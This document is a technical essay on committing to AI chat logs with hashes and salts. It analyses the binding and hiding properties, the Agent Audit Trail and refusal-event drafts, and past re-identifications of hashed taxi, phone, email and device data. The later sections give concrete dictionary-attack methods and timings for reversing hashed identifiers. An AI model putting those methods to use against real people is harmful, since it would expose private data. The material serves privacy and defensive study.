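# Committing to Records of AI Interactions: Verifiability and Privacy

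## What a commitment to an AI record must do

A cryptographic commitment is a short value, often only 32 bytes long, that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. If someone publishes the value and later hands over the data, a checker can confirm that the data is exactly the same. Operators of AI systems can commit in this way to their records of what a user asked, what the model answered and which safeguards applied in each interaction. Outsiders can then check that a record hasn't changed without having to trust the operator. But these records contain things people told a chatbot in confidence, and some ways of computing the value let a stranger test guesses about their contents.

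### A log that its keeper can edit

When people disagree about what an AI system did, the main evidence is usually a log that the operator writes, stores and can change. In July 2026 the New York Times and other news organisations asked a federal judge to sanction OpenAI in their copyright suit. According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, they accused the company of deleting ChatGPT conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and outputs for their content. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* that the publishers also allege OpenAI replaced millions of logs in the sample they had requested. These are one side's allegations, and neither side can settle them quickly with an ordinary log, because a replaced conversation can look just like an original.

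The settings an AI ran under can matter as much as what it said. In November 2025 OpenAI answered a lawsuit over the death by suicide of a 16-year-old by citing a "full reading of his chat history" and saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). His parents allege that OpenAI had loosened the guardrails on self-harm conversations months before his death, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*. To weigh these accounts, a court needs both the conversation and the rules in force on each day of it.

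*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) works through a similar invented case, in which a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage that the underwriters later find unsuitable for the customer. The bank's reviewers need to know which version of the model was live then, which prompt templates and generation settings were active, and who approved the rollout. In many deployments they would have to piece this together from experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets the similar goal that authorised parties should be able to reconstruct and verify what an AI agent did, with the help of tamper-evident logs. Some operators are legally required to keep logs anyway.

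Security researchers have long studied untrustworthy record-keepers. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) consider a log written solely by an untrusted party. Clients send events to this party, and auditors challenge it to prove that the events remain in the log unaltered. Crosby and Wallach try to ensure that an auditor who checks will notice if the log's keeper destroys or alters data in its custody, since they regard preventing this as impractical. They stress that tampering will go unnoticed if nobody checks.

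They also leave the secrecy of the entries to encryption or some other outside technique. That is reasonable for a paper about tampering, but a commitment to AI records must also protect secrecy, because the operator has to give the short value to outsiders for it to be useful, and that value may reveal information about the entries. A commitment also can't ensure that the entries are true. If an operator records the wrong filter setting at the start, the commitment only binds the operator to that setting.

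### An example record

Here is an invented record from a general-purpose chatbot.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Prompt | "I tested positive for HIV in March. Do I have to tell my new employer?" |
| Output | Four paragraphs on medical disclosure at work |
| User identifier | 40718236 |
| Policy version | 2026-11-b |
| Filter threshold | 0.80 |
| Refusal flag | No |
| Time | 1 December 2026, 14:03:27 UTC |

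The policy version identifies the content rules in force. The filter threshold is the score above which an automatic classifier blocks a request, and the refusal flag records whether the system declined to answer. A real record would also identify the model and its system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator gives it. After a complaint, an operator might want to claim that the threshold was 0.60, and the new employer might want to see the prompt. A good commitment must prevent the operator from changing the recorded threshold without detection, and it must not reveal the prompt to the employer.

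### Hash functions and commitments

The usual building block is a cryptographic hash function, a public procedure that turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256, for example, always gives 256 bits. The same input always gives the same output, but a small change to the input, such as 0.80 to 0.81, gives an output with no visible relation to the old one. It should be infeasible to recover an unknown input from its output, or to find a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same output. Collisions must exist, because there are far more possible inputs than the 2^256 outputs, so the commitment is secure only if nobody can find one. The protection against recovering inputs has a large exception, because anyone who can guess the input can hash the guess and compare the outputs.

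A commitment adds a protocol in two phases. Damgård and Nielsen (2008), in *Commitment Schemes and Zero-Knowledge Protocols*, explain it with a padlocked box. The committer writes a value on paper, locks it in the box and gives the box away, and may later hand over the key. In the notation of Rotem (2023), in *Topics in Cryptography (CS 355) Lecture #3*, the committer takes a message *m*, picks a random value *r* and computes

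*c* = Commit(*m*; *r*).

The committer publishes *c* in the commit phase. To open the commitment, the committer reveals *m* and *r*, and the checker repeats the computation to see whether it produces *c*. The simplest version hashes *m* and *r* together. In that version, *r* is a salt, a random value that protects guessable data only while it stays secret. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), for instance, has the committer draw a fresh 32-byte salt for each item. A keyed hash, such as the standard construction HMAC, is a hash the operator computes with a secret key.

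*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the example of an insurance company whose model has passed an audit. The company wants to keep the model private, and its customers want to know that it still uses the model that passed. If the company publishes a commitment to the model during the audit, it cannot later switch to another model and still match that commitment. A commitment can bind a chatbot operator to its filter threshold in the same way.

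### Binding and hiding

Binding protects the checker by preventing the operator from opening *c* to data other than what was committed. A scheme is perfectly binding if each *c* can be opened to at most one message, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't help the operator cheat. It is computationally binding if second openings may exist but no feasible computation can find one, except with negligible probability. Commitments built on a hash like SHA-256 are computationally binding, because different inputs can have the same hash.

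Hiding protects the data from the reader, and Rotem defines it through a game. An adversary names two messages, *m*₀ and *m*₁. The committer picks one by a fair coin flip and hands over a commitment *c* to it, and the adversary guesses which message was picked. The scheme is computationally hiding if no feasible adversary can beat the 1/2 chance of a blind guess by more than a negligible amount. It is perfectly hiding if *c* has exactly the same probability distribution for both messages, so even an adversary with unlimited computing power wins only half the time.

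This definition lets the adversary choose the two messages, which could be "refused" and "not refused". A hiding commitment must therefore protect a field with two possible values as well as it protects a long letter. A plain hash, which covers the data alone, fails because the adversary can hash both messages, see which one matches, and win every time. A stronger hash function would not help. The random value *r* is included to prevent this attack, and Damgård and Nielsen say that any scheme would be "completely insecure" if the committer made no random choices.

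They also warn that a problem can be computationally hard in the formal sense and still be easy at the sizes a real system uses. The formal definitions describe what happens as the security parameter (roughly, the key length) grows without limit, so a claim that a deployed scheme is computationally hiding needs concrete numbers to support it.

### Why no scheme is perfect on both counts

It would be nice to have perfect binding and perfect hiding together. The refusal flag is enough to show that this is impossible.

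Suppose the operator commits to "no" using the random value *r*, and publishes the commitment *c*. If there is some value *r*′ for which Commit(yes; *r*′) also equals *c*, an operator with unlimited computing power can find it by trying every possible value and later open *c* as "yes", so the scheme is not perfectly binding. If there is no such *r*′, a reader with unlimited computing power can establish this by the same search and conclude that the flag must be "no", so the scheme is not perfectly hiding.

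As Damgård and Nielsen point out, the argument covers any protocol between two parties in which each sees everything the other sends. It need not hold for protocols that use noisy channels or have many participants. It also doesn't apply to quantum communication, but quantum communication alone still cannot provide both guarantees against unlimited computing power.

A designer has to decide which guarantee may rest on limits to computing power, and a sensible test is how long each must last. Binding has to hold until the last auditor has finished checking, while hiding has to hold for as long as copies of the published value survive and somebody would mind the disclosure, which could be a lifetime for an HIV diagnosis. This favours perfect hiding with computational binding for personal fields. The case for perfect hiding is much weaker for a policy version, which the operator may well announce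 anyway.

### How guessable each field is

If a scheme is not hiding, how much it reveals depends on the guess space, which is the set of values a field could plausibly hold, weighted by how likely each is. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes hashing all the traffic entering and leaving an AI data centre, so that an inspector can later demand the data behind any hash. The paper notes that if a message can take only ten values, the inspector can hash all ten in advance and identify the message by its hash. A model's output, sent one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, is not much harder to guess, since a typical vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens.

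In running text, only some tokens are likely to follow the previous one, so Cankaya and colleagues assume that a guesser would need to try about 1,000 of the 200,000.

In the example record, the refusal flag is the easiest field to guess because it has only two possible values. If the service refuses one request in fifty, guessing "no" is right 98% of the time, even without the hash. An operator that revises its policy weekly has about 50 policy versions a year, and a threshold between 0 and 1 with two decimal places has 101 possible values. The time, to the second, has 86,400 possible values if the day is known and about 31.5 million if only the year is known. An eight-digit user identifier has 100 million possible values.

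Free text is harder to guess than any of these, but how much harder varies. A stock refusal may be one of a handful of messages, while four paragraphs of new prose have far too many possible versions to list. Prompts vary in the same way. Cankaya and colleagues describe user inputs as "inherently high-entropy", meaning very hard to predict, which is true of a long original prompt but not of "hello" or a question that thousands of people paste from the same web page. The HIV question is somewhere in between, because its subject is easy to suspect but a guess has to match every character.

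Committing to all seven fields as a single string makes guessing harder, because the guesser has to get every field right at once. Cankaya and colleagues observe that unpredictable metadata, such as the timestamp of a response, can defeat guessing altogether if the guesser does not know it. Whether the guesser knows it depends on who the guesser is.

### Who is reading

Most people who see a published commitment have no connection to the record. They should learn only that the operator had committed to some record by a certain date. They should not be able to learn anything about its fields, including the refusal flag, or tell that two records belong to the same user.

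An auditor learns more, because the operator opens some of the fields. A regulator checking filter thresholds should be able to confirm that the 0.80 in the opened field is the value the operator committed to in December, without learning any of the prompt. But if the operator opens the output, and it is four paragraphs on disclosing a medical condition at work, the auditor can infer roughly what the user asked, and no commitment scheme can prevent that. Opened fields also leave fewer plausible values for the closed ones, which makes them easier to guess. Cankaya and colleagues therefore treat their inspector as someone who might try to guess the closed fields, and it seems wise to treat auditors of AI records the same way.

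The hardest reader to protect against is someone who already suspects a particular prompt or person. The new employer, for example, may have heard a rumour, know the employee's account number and have a fair idea of the day. Having 100 million possible identifiers does not help, because the employer only wants to confirm or rule out one. The published value should leave the employer exactly as unsure as before. This is the hiding game again, with the messages "this employee" and "somebody else", and a scheme can lose it even if it keeps out every casual reader.

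## Plain hashes of prompts, outputs and settings

The simplest commitment an operator can publish is a plain hash. The operator runs a prompt, output or setting through SHA-256 and logs the result. Plain hashes are binding but not hiding, yet designers of AI logs still choose them, for decent reasons.

### Why designers choose them

Anyone who holds the text can check it. Suppose the user in the example record saved the conversation and later complains to a regulator. The regulator can hash the saved prompt and look for the result in the log, without needing anything further from the operator. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, proposes a log format for this kind of check, so that outsiders can establish whether an AI system really refused a particular request. (SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust, is an architecture for append-only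 logs of signed statements.)

Plain hashes also don't require the operator to keep a secret. With salts, the operator must store a random value for each record for as long as anyone might audit it, and a record can never be opened if its salt is lost.

A third attraction of plain hashes is that the same file gives the same hash everywhere. Kamimura's format has an optional hash of the generated output, which lets an investigator match a log entry to the provenance data attached to an image or video. If each system added its own salt, the hashes would no longer match.

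Hashes keep the text of prompts and outputs out of the log. Kamimura wants this so that a log of refusals doesn't become a collection of harmful material. The software library by Ojewale and colleagues records hashes of requests and responses to limit the sensitive content in its audit trail. They don't cover how to keep the stored trail confidential, but they note that an operator who logs sensitive metadata would also need access controls and encryption.

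### Confirming a guess

A plain hash is easy to check and easy to guess for the same reason, since checking and guessing are the same computation. The regulator hashes a text that the user supplied. The new employer, who only suspects what the text was, does this:

1. Get the published hash, and find out which hash function and text format the operator used. A log format has to state both openly, or honest checkers couldn't use it.
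2. List the values that the field might hold.
3. Hash each value on the list.
4. Compare the results with the published hash.

In a guessing attack, someone hashes a list of candidate texts and compares each result with the recorded hash. A match confirms the guess, and a miss rules out that exact text. An employer with one specific suspicion needs only one entry on the list.

But the hash of a wrong guess doesn't show how close the guess was. If the employer guesses every word correctly but the user typed "hiv" in lower case or left two spaces after a full stop, the two hashes will look unrelated.

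### Equal inputs give equal hashes

The other leak is that anyone who can see the hashes can sort them to find which records share a prompt or a user, without knowing or guessing the prompt or the user's identity.

Researchers rely on this property. *WildChat* (2024), a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, contains a hash of each user's IP address. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of how people form habits with chatbots, the hashed addresses and other metadata make it possible to analyse users' behaviour over time. *InstCache* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used the hashed addresses to find prompts sent more than once from the same address. Neither analysis required the addresses themselves. WildChat's users had agreed to the collection, but an operator's log would link the records of people who had not.

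The two leaks also reinforce each other. Suppose the employee once forwarded a harmless chatbot answer about cover letters to the new employer. If the employer can see the log, it can hash that answer to find its record, then use the user hash in that record to find all the employee's other records. The prompts in those records are still hashed, but the employer now knows whose they are and has far fewer records to check when testing a suspicion about HIV.

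Equal hashes can be useful for safeguard settings. If all records from 1 to 7 December share one settings hash and all later records share another, an auditor can tell when the operator changed the settings without seeing them.

### The example record, field by field

Suppose the operator hashes each of the seven fields separately and publishes the results.

| Field | What equal hashes show | What a guesser can confirm |
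|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Which records contain the same prompt, word for word | A suspected question, if every character is right |
| Output | Which users received an identical answer, usually a stock reply | A known stock refusal, but not four paragraphs of new prose |
| User identifier | All the records of one user | That a record belongs to account 40718236 |
| Policy version | When the rules changed | Which version applied |
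| Filter threshold | When the threshold changed | The exact threshold |
| Refusal flag | Which requests had the same outcome | The outcome |
| Time | Which records fall in the same second | The second, if the guesser has a rough idea of the date |

Hashing the refusal flag is pointless, since that column would contain only two different hashes. The user identifier is the most worrying field because it is short, has a fixed format and appears in every record of the same person.

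The operator could instead hash all seven fields together. That makes guessing harder, and it removes nearly all the equal hashes, because the time and the user identifier differ from record to record. But an auditor checking the filter threshold would also have to see the prompt, and a user with a saved conversation would need to know the recorded settings to check it.

### The Agent Audit Trail draft

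Two recent proposals use plain hashes for AI records. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Individuals wrote both drafts, and the IETF has endorsed neither.

Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, describes a log format for AI agents that act with little human supervision. Version -01, from August 2026, bars raw inputs and outputs from the log's records and requires SHA-256 hashes in their place. Other hash fields cover:

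- the parameters that an agent sends to a tool, and the tool's response
- the description of a task that it delegates to another agent
- its reasoning
- its configuration at the start of a session.

None of these hashes includes a salt or a key. The format has an optional random value, called a nonce, for detecting replayed records, but it is stored next to the hashes in the record and isn't an input to them.

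Another field, the content fingerprint, is a hash of everything in an action before any redaction. Sharif writes that it "cannot be reversed to recover the original data". Nobody knows how to reverse SHA-256, but someone can still guess the data, hash the guess and check whether the two hashes match. This risk will often be small for the fingerprint, because it can cover the input, the output and the agent's reasoning together, and nobody is going to guess pages of reasoning exactly.

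The hash of a tool's parameters is much more exposed. In Sharif's worked example, a payment agent runs a sanctions check before it transfers £500. The check's parameters might be little more than a name, in which case anyone with access to the record could test whether it concerned a particular customer. Sharif seems to recognise that hashing doesn't make data anonymous, since the passage on erasure requires operators to identify records that contain personal data "even in hashed form".

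The privacy risk depends heavily on who can see the records. Sharif recommends storing a single hash for each session in a separate append-only system. That hash reveals very little on its own, because it depends on every earlier record in the session, and each record has a random identifier that an outsider could not guess. The risk begins when someone such as a regulator, a customer's reviewer or an opponent in court obtains the records themselves.

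### The refusal-events draft

Version -04 of Kamimura's format, from October 2026, has the operator log every request before any safety check begins. The entry must include a SHA-256 or stronger hash of the prompt, and the operator must not store the original prompt.

An optional field, the actor hash, identifies the user. Kamimura describes it only as a "pseudonymized hash of the requesting entity", so how well it protects the user's privacy depends on what the operator hashes. If the operator hashes the account number, the employer in the example can do the same and find the employee's requests. If it hashes a random pseudonym and keeps the list of pseudonyms secret, which is close to what Kamimura recommends, the employer can't use the account number to find them. But all the requests under one pseudonym can still be linked to each other.

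The outcome isn't hashed. A refusal appears as an entry marked "DENY", which may give a risk category such as self-harm promotion or terrorist content. Someone who confirms a guess about a refused prompt may therefore also learn what the operator's system flagged the user for. The category also makes guessing easier by narrowing down what the prompt could have been.

These risks are still mostly theoretical. Kamimura knows of no outside implementation of the format. Sharif's format may be closer to practical use, since Sharif thanks independent implementers in the acknowledgements for building production code on the previous version.

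### Sample hashes that anyone can recognise

Both drafts contain sample records with shortened hashes, and several of these are easy to identify.

| Start of the hash | Text with that hash | Use in the sample records |
|---|---|---|
| 9f86d081884c7d65 | the word "test" | An agent's input in Sharif's draft, a reference image in Kamimura's |
| e3b0c44298fc1c14 | an empty string | A tool's parameters in Sharif's draft, the user in Kamimura's |
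| 7f83b1657ff1fc53 | "Hello World!" | The prompt in Kamimura's draft |
| 6b86b273ff34fce1 | the digit "1" | An agent's reasoning in Sharif's draft |

These are placeholders and expose nobody. Kamimura's sample, for example, records an image generator refusing the prompt "Hello World!" as a request for non-consensual intimate imagery. But they show that a plain hash does little to hide a short string. Many programmers recognize the hash of the empty string because it appears whenever a program hashes nothing by mistake. Someone reading a real log would soon recognize the hashes of "yes", "no" and "hello" too.

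### What happened to salting

In version -00, dated 10 January 2026 and titled *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT Transparency Logs*, Kamimura already warns that unsalted hashes may be vulnerable to guessing attacks if an adversary has a list of candidate prompts. Kamimura presents salting as an optional extra that adds operational complexity, and writes, "This specification does not mandate salting."

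Kamimura's version -01, dated 29 January, has the same wording. Its notes list "Removed salting as normative requirement" among the changes since -00, but version -00 as posted contains no such requirement. The notes at the top of -00, which are labelled as revision notes for -01, already include the same line. Most likely, an earlier, unposted text required salts and Kamimura dropped the requirement before posting anything, but neither version confirms this.

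By version -02, also dated January 2026, Kamimura had cut salting from the discussion of dictionary attacks. Kamimura didn't explain the cut in version -03's revision notes, which cover the changes made in -02. Version -04 doesn't mention salts.

The early versions do give a reason for hesitating. If an operator uses salts, Kamimura writes, verification has to remain possible "without disclosing the salt to third parties". This is very hard because nobody can recompute a salted hash without the salt, so a designer who insists on it will probably end up with plain hashes. The condition also looks stricter than necessary. An auditor entitled to see a prompt learns nothing more about the user from its salt, so the operator could hand over both together. However, people with a saved copy could no longer check the log unaided.

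### The defences that remain

Version -04 lists access controls on log queries, rate limiting, and limited retention as defences against guessing. All three restrict access to the log, but they don't make the hashed content any harder to guess from its hash. They may therefore not protect a hash that is already public, perhaps because the operator filed the record in court or because a transparency log shows its entries to everyone.

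Access controls cannot stop someone who already has the hash from testing guesses against it on a private computer, without querying the log again. Even while the log is closed, access controls do not stop people with permission to read it, such as auditors, from doing the same.

Rate limiting works well on a login page because each password guess has to go through the server, but a guess can be tested against a published hash without one. A query limit can slow down someone collecting many hashes, as can monitoring bulk queries, which the first two versions also listed. Neither limits how many guesses a person can make at a hash they already have.

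Under limited retention, the operator eventually deletes its own copy, but this does not delete anyone else's. Kamimura's deployment advice also conflicts with short retention. Kamimura suggests keeping events for at least six months in voluntary use, at least two years where record-keeping rules apply and at least five years for the highest assurance. In that last case, Kamimura also recommends registering events with several transparency services, so more parties hold copies.

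These measures are worth having for a log that stays closed, and Kamimura doesn't require operators to make their prompt hashes public. But the format exists so that outsiders can check refusals, and the measures no longer restrain any outsider who receives the entries.

### How often prompts repeat

How much a plain hash reveals about a prompt depends partly on how often people send the same prompt. Several studies of public chat datasets report how often prompts repeat, mostly because the data needed cleaning before use.

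Exact repeats between different people seem to be fairly rare. To see whether a chatbot service could save computing power by reusing old answers, Zou and colleagues counted repeated opening prompts in WildChat. They first removed repeats from the same hashed address, and prompts with very short answers, to get rid of test messages such as "hi" and "111". Only 3.7% of the remaining prompts were repeated. The most common appeared 3,551 times and the next 155 times.

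An operator's log would contain more equal hashes than this suggests, because it would include everything Zou and colleagues filtered out. Greetings hardly matter for privacy, but repeats from the same address can link one user's records even when the log has no user identifier.

Uncleaned data is much more repetitive, and a lot of the repetition seems to come from software. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) examined LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations from a free online service, and found the prompt "Write a single dot and wait for my prompt" almost 1,000 times. Removing templated prompts and any opening message that appeared more than three times cut the English part from 777,000 conversations to 295,000. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that users of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models, often submit identical prompts within a month and from one month to the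 next.

WildChat has the same problem with templates, which are fixed texts with a part that changes. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found one template in as many as 81,196 conversations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes large families of near-identical prompts from image-generation and data-labelling bots. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports the highest figure. In a later release of 4.8 million conversations, it counted 500-character openings shared by at least 100 conversations. The 774 such openings accounted for 39% of the dataset. The ten most common made up over 15%, and nine of them arrived in sudden bursts after September 2024.

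Two prompts that share a template but differ in one word have unrelated hashes, so the 39% is not the share of prompts with a matching hash elsewhere in the data. A template does make a prompt easier to guess, because someone who knows the fixed text only has to guess the rest. If the changing part is the name of a country, there are about 200 possibilities, but if it is a customer's review of a product, the prompt is still hard to guess.

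System prompts can be even more standardised. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025), a study of chatbot plugins that websites obtain from outside suppliers, found that 31% of the system prompts it examined were exact copies of known templates. Anyone with the templates could identify those prompts from their plain hashes. That may be harmless for a stock text, but it shows that hashing settings doesn't necessarily keep them secret.

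No study appears to have measured how many prompts an outsider could recover from a log of their hashes. The repetition figures can't substitute for that measurement, because they come from free public services with a lot of automated traffic, and people who confide in a chatbot about their health may well write less predictable prompts. Rare prompts can also be guessable. Even if the HIV question occurs only once in the log, an employer who has heard the rumour could still guess its exact wording.

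## How hashed personal data has been re-identified

Since 2014, researchers have recovered taxi licence numbers, phone numbers and email addresses from plain hashes, often nearly all of them. This data is shorter and more regular than prompts. Some of the datasets also identified people through the times and places stored next to the hashes, and a better hash would not have prevented this.

### The New York taxi records

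In 2014 the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission released its records of the previous year's taxi trips to Chris Whong, who had requested them under freedom-of-information law and then made them public. Pandurangan, a software engineer who examined the files, counted more than 173 million trips. Each record contained the place and time of the pick-up and drop-off, along with hashes of the driver's licence number and the taxi's medallion number, which anyone can read off the taxi's roof sign. The commission had created the hashes with MD5, an older hash function.

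The first clue was a driver who seemed to be doing an incredible amount of business. FlowingData's *Lessons from improperly anonymized taxi logs* (2014) quotes Pandurangan's account that he thought the driver's hash looked familiar, and it turned out to be the MD5 hash of the character "0". The driver was a data collection error, presumably many trips with no licence number entered, but the hash showed how the commission had disguised the other drivers.

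Pandurangan reversed the rest in less than two hours, according to Route Fifty's *How a Software Engineer Deanonymized Data on 173 Million NYC Taxi Trips* (2014). He had few possible inputs to try because both numbers follow fixed patterns. The medallion number in his example, 3A37, is a digit, a letter and two more digits, a pattern that allows only 26,000 numbers. In a post quoted by Gawker's *Public NYC Taxicab Database Lets You See How Celebrities Tip*, he explained that a hash is hard to reverse for someone who knows nothing about the input, but "in this case we know a lot about what the inputs look like".

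MetaFilter's *Taxis, Rainbows and Stars* (2014) quotes Pandurangan as saying that anyone could now work out who drove each trip, calculate a driver's gross income or infer where the driver lived.

Even if the commission had used SHA-256 instead of MD5, someone could still have hashed every valid licence number and compared the results. Gawker calls MD5 "notoriously weak", and people can construct two inputs with the same MD5 hash, but that weakness played no part in the re-identification.

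### Why structured identifiers fail

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) explain the general problem in a joint paper, *Introduction to the hash function as a personal data pseudonymisation technique* (2019). Their example is a Spanish mobile number. With its country code it has twelve characters, which take up 96 bits of storage, and nobody could try 2^96 values. But most of those values aren't phone numbers. The more someone knows about the number, the fewer values remain:

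| What someone knows about the number | Values that remain | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| It has eleven digits and one other symbol | 2 trillion | 41 |
| It is Spanish | 1 billion | 30 |
| It is a mobile number, so it starts with 6 or 7 | 200 million | 28 |
| It is in use | Under 60 million | 26 |
| It belongs to the largest operator, whose numbers are on a list | Under 20 million | 24 |

The paper gives 20 bits for the last row, but it takes about 24 bits to distinguish 20 million values. A desktop computer that can hash a million values a second would finish hashing that row in under 20 seconds.

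The AEPD and EDPS call this kind of regularity "order", and they point out that it helps both the company using the hashes and anyone trying to reverse them. A company that hashes its customers' phone numbers wants each customer to have a different hash. There are so few valid numbers compared with possible hashes that two customers will almost certainly never share one, so someone who guesses a number and gets a matching hash has found the right customer. A longer hash doesn't prevent this, because there are still only 20 million numbers to try.

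### Phone numbers

Marx, Zimmer and colleagues (2018), in *Hashing of personally identifiable information is not sufficient*, tested the claims of web tracking companies, which hash email and IP addresses and then describe their data as pseudonymous. They also examined phone numbers, calculating that at most 811 trillion are possible worldwide and that trying them all against a SHA-256 hash would take about 11 days. If the number was known to be German, the search took at most two and a half hours in their experiments.

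That worldwide figure was far too high. Hagen, Weinert and colleagues (2022), in *Contact Discovery in Mobile Messengers*, compiled a database of the prefixes and lengths that mobile numbers really have, and were left with 118 billion. They were interested in how messaging apps find out which of a user's contacts have an account. Some apps upload the whole address book in hashed form, supposedly so that the company can't read it. The times needed to try every number fell quickly from one publication to the next:

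| Published | Numbers to try | Hash function | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 811 trillion | SHA-256 | About 11 days (calculated) |
| 2021 | 118 billion | SHA-1 | Over 15 hours |
| 2022 | 118 billion | SHA-1 | 37 to 65 seconds |
| 2022 | 118 billion | SHA-256 | 134 to 302 seconds |

The 2021 row comes from the conference version of the same study. Both versions used a consumer-grade graphics card, and most of the improvement between them came from better use of the hardware. That improvement is a reason to distrust any claim that a hash is safe because reversing it currently takes a certain number of hours.

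The ranges in the 2022 rows depend on how many hashes Hagen and colleagues tried to reverse at once. With SHA-256, they needed 134 seconds for 10,000 hashes and 302 seconds for a million. A hundred times as many hashes took little more than twice as long, because the guesser hashes each candidate once and can then compare it with the whole collection. An AI operator's log would also be a large collection, so guessing would take much less time per record than attacking one record alone.

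The number of possible mobile numbers also varies widely by country. Germany has about 538 million and the United States about 506 million, but Austria has nearly 94 billion, which is more than 10,000 for each inhabitant and most of the worldwide total. A format with many unused values is harder to search, although Hagen and colleagues note that phone companies assign numbers in blocks, so the ones in use are not spread evenly.

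These benchmarks did not expose anyone's address book. But the messaging companies already held the real hashes, and anyone who broke into their servers would have them too. Signal removed hash-based contact discovery from its Android app in September 2020 and later discontinued it altogether. In 2022, most of the messengers in Hagen and colleagues' survey, including Wire and Wickr Me, still relied on hashing.

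Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, checked more than 100 million phone numbers an hour against WhatsApp's servers to see which had accounts, and WhatsApp did not stop them. They did not reverse any hashes, but their census of about three billion accounts shows that an outsider can find out which numbers are in use, and there are far fewer of those than valid numbers.

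### Contact hashes in AirDrop

AirDrop, Apple's service for sending files between nearby devices, was on more than 1.5 billion devices in 2021. By default, only the owner's contacts can discover a device. To identify contacts, devices exchanged SHA-256 hashes of their owners' phone numbers and email addresses, and each compared the hashes it received with its own address book.

Heinrich, Hollick and colleagues (2021), in *PrivateDrop*, found that this gave the hashes to strangers. A sender's device sent them to any nearby device that presented itself as a receiver. A receiver's device replied with its own hashes only if it recognised the sender, but this still let a well-known person collect the details of people they had never saved as contacts. The paper gives the example of a manager whose employees all have the manager's number in their phones.

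Two people who already have each other's phone numbers learn nothing by exchanging hashes of those numbers. The same is true of an auditor who holds a prompt and checks it against a log. In both cases, the harm comes from giving the hash to someone who doesn't already have the data.

In *PrivateDrop*, Heinrich and colleagues took their timings for recovering phone numbers from the 2021 messenger study instead of measuring their own. Each number took milliseconds in that study, and they expected SHA-256 to take about three times as long as SHA-1. This estimate was reasonable, since the ratio was between three and five in the 2022 benchmarks. They considered email addresses harder to recover, but still feasible because many follow a common format or appear in old data breaches.

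The researchers told Apple about the problem in May 2019 and again in October 2020, according to The Record's *AirDrop bugs expose Apple users email addresses phone numbers*. They also built a replacement protocol that reveals only the contact details the other person already has, and it added no noticeable delay. On their PrivateDrop website they wrote that, as of 20 April 2021, Apple had not indicated that it was working on a solution.

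### Email addresses

Email addresses vary in length and can contain almost any name, so nobody can try every possible one, but people use only a tiny fraction of them. In *Four cents to deanonymize*, Acar, Englehardt and Narayanan cite an estimate of about 5 billion existing addresses. They calculated that, at 2018 prices, one rented machine could compute the MD5 hashes of all 5 billion in about ten milliseconds for less than a hundredth of a cent.

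Finding out which email addresses exist is harder. Acar and colleagues report that earlier studies, which guessed addresses from popular names and common formats, recovered between 42% and 70% of those they tried. Some companies sold the recovery of hashed addresses as a service. Datafinder charged $0.04 for each hashed address, promised to recover 70% of them, and for a small extra fee supplied the person's name, postal address and phone number. Infutor said it had reversed nearly three million hashed addresses.

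In the most thorough and most recent test, *Anonymity, Consent, And Other Noble Lies*, Reardon, Egelman and colleagues (2026) obtained more than six million hashed email addresses from four data brokers, companies that trade in personal data. The brokers maintained that hashing made the data anonymous. Reardon and colleagues recovered 88% of the addresses by comparing the hashes with those of 1.7 billion addresses from past data breaches. Techniques that researchers had developed for guessing passwords brought the total to 97%.

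They then repeated the test without breach data, using only invented addresses in typical formats at the most popular email providers, and still recovered more than half. This result matters more than the 97% for anyone designing a log, because it means that someone with no list of real addresses could still guess many of them.

Reardon and colleagues also wrote to a random sample of the people they had identified, and 369 of them answered a survey. Of these, 99% did not remember agreeing to the sale of their data, and 94% opposed the sale. More than three quarters said they planned to ask for their data to be deleted.

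### Device addresses

Every Wi-Fi device has a MAC address, a hardware identifier that it includes in its radio signals. Some companies have used these addresses to track people's movements, for instance through shops. Demir, Cunche and Lauradoux examined these companies' promises in *Analysing the privacy policies of Wi-Fi trackers* and found that hashing the addresses did not make them anonymous. A MAC address is 48 bits long, which allows about 281 trillion values, a third of the total that Marx and colleagues assumed for phone numbers. Many of these values belong to no device, since half of the address normally identifies the manufacturer.

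In *The Pitfalls of Hashing for Privacy*, Demir, Kumar and colleagues (2018) examine the use of hashing for device addresses, email addresses and Google Safe Browsing, a service that warns people about dangerous websites. They conclude that hashing is "only rarely effective" at anonymising data. They argue that it can at best provide an anonymity set, a group of people any of whom might be behind a particular hash.

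A full-length hash normally matches only one plausible input. A designer would have to shorten the hash a lot before several plausible inputs shared each value. Signal had cut its phone number hashes from 20 bytes to 10, but Hagen and colleagues note that every possible number still had its own hash.

Shortening the hash is no use for a commitment. If the thresholds 0.80 and 0.60 had the same hash, a reader couldn't tell which one the operator had recorded, but the operator could also open the commitment as either, so it would no longer bind the operator to the recorded threshold.

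### Identification from the surrounding data

If the taxi commission had given each driver and taxi a random code and destroyed the list linking the codes to the real numbers, nobody could have reversed the codes. Many people would still have been identifiable, because the records also showed where and when each trip began and ended.

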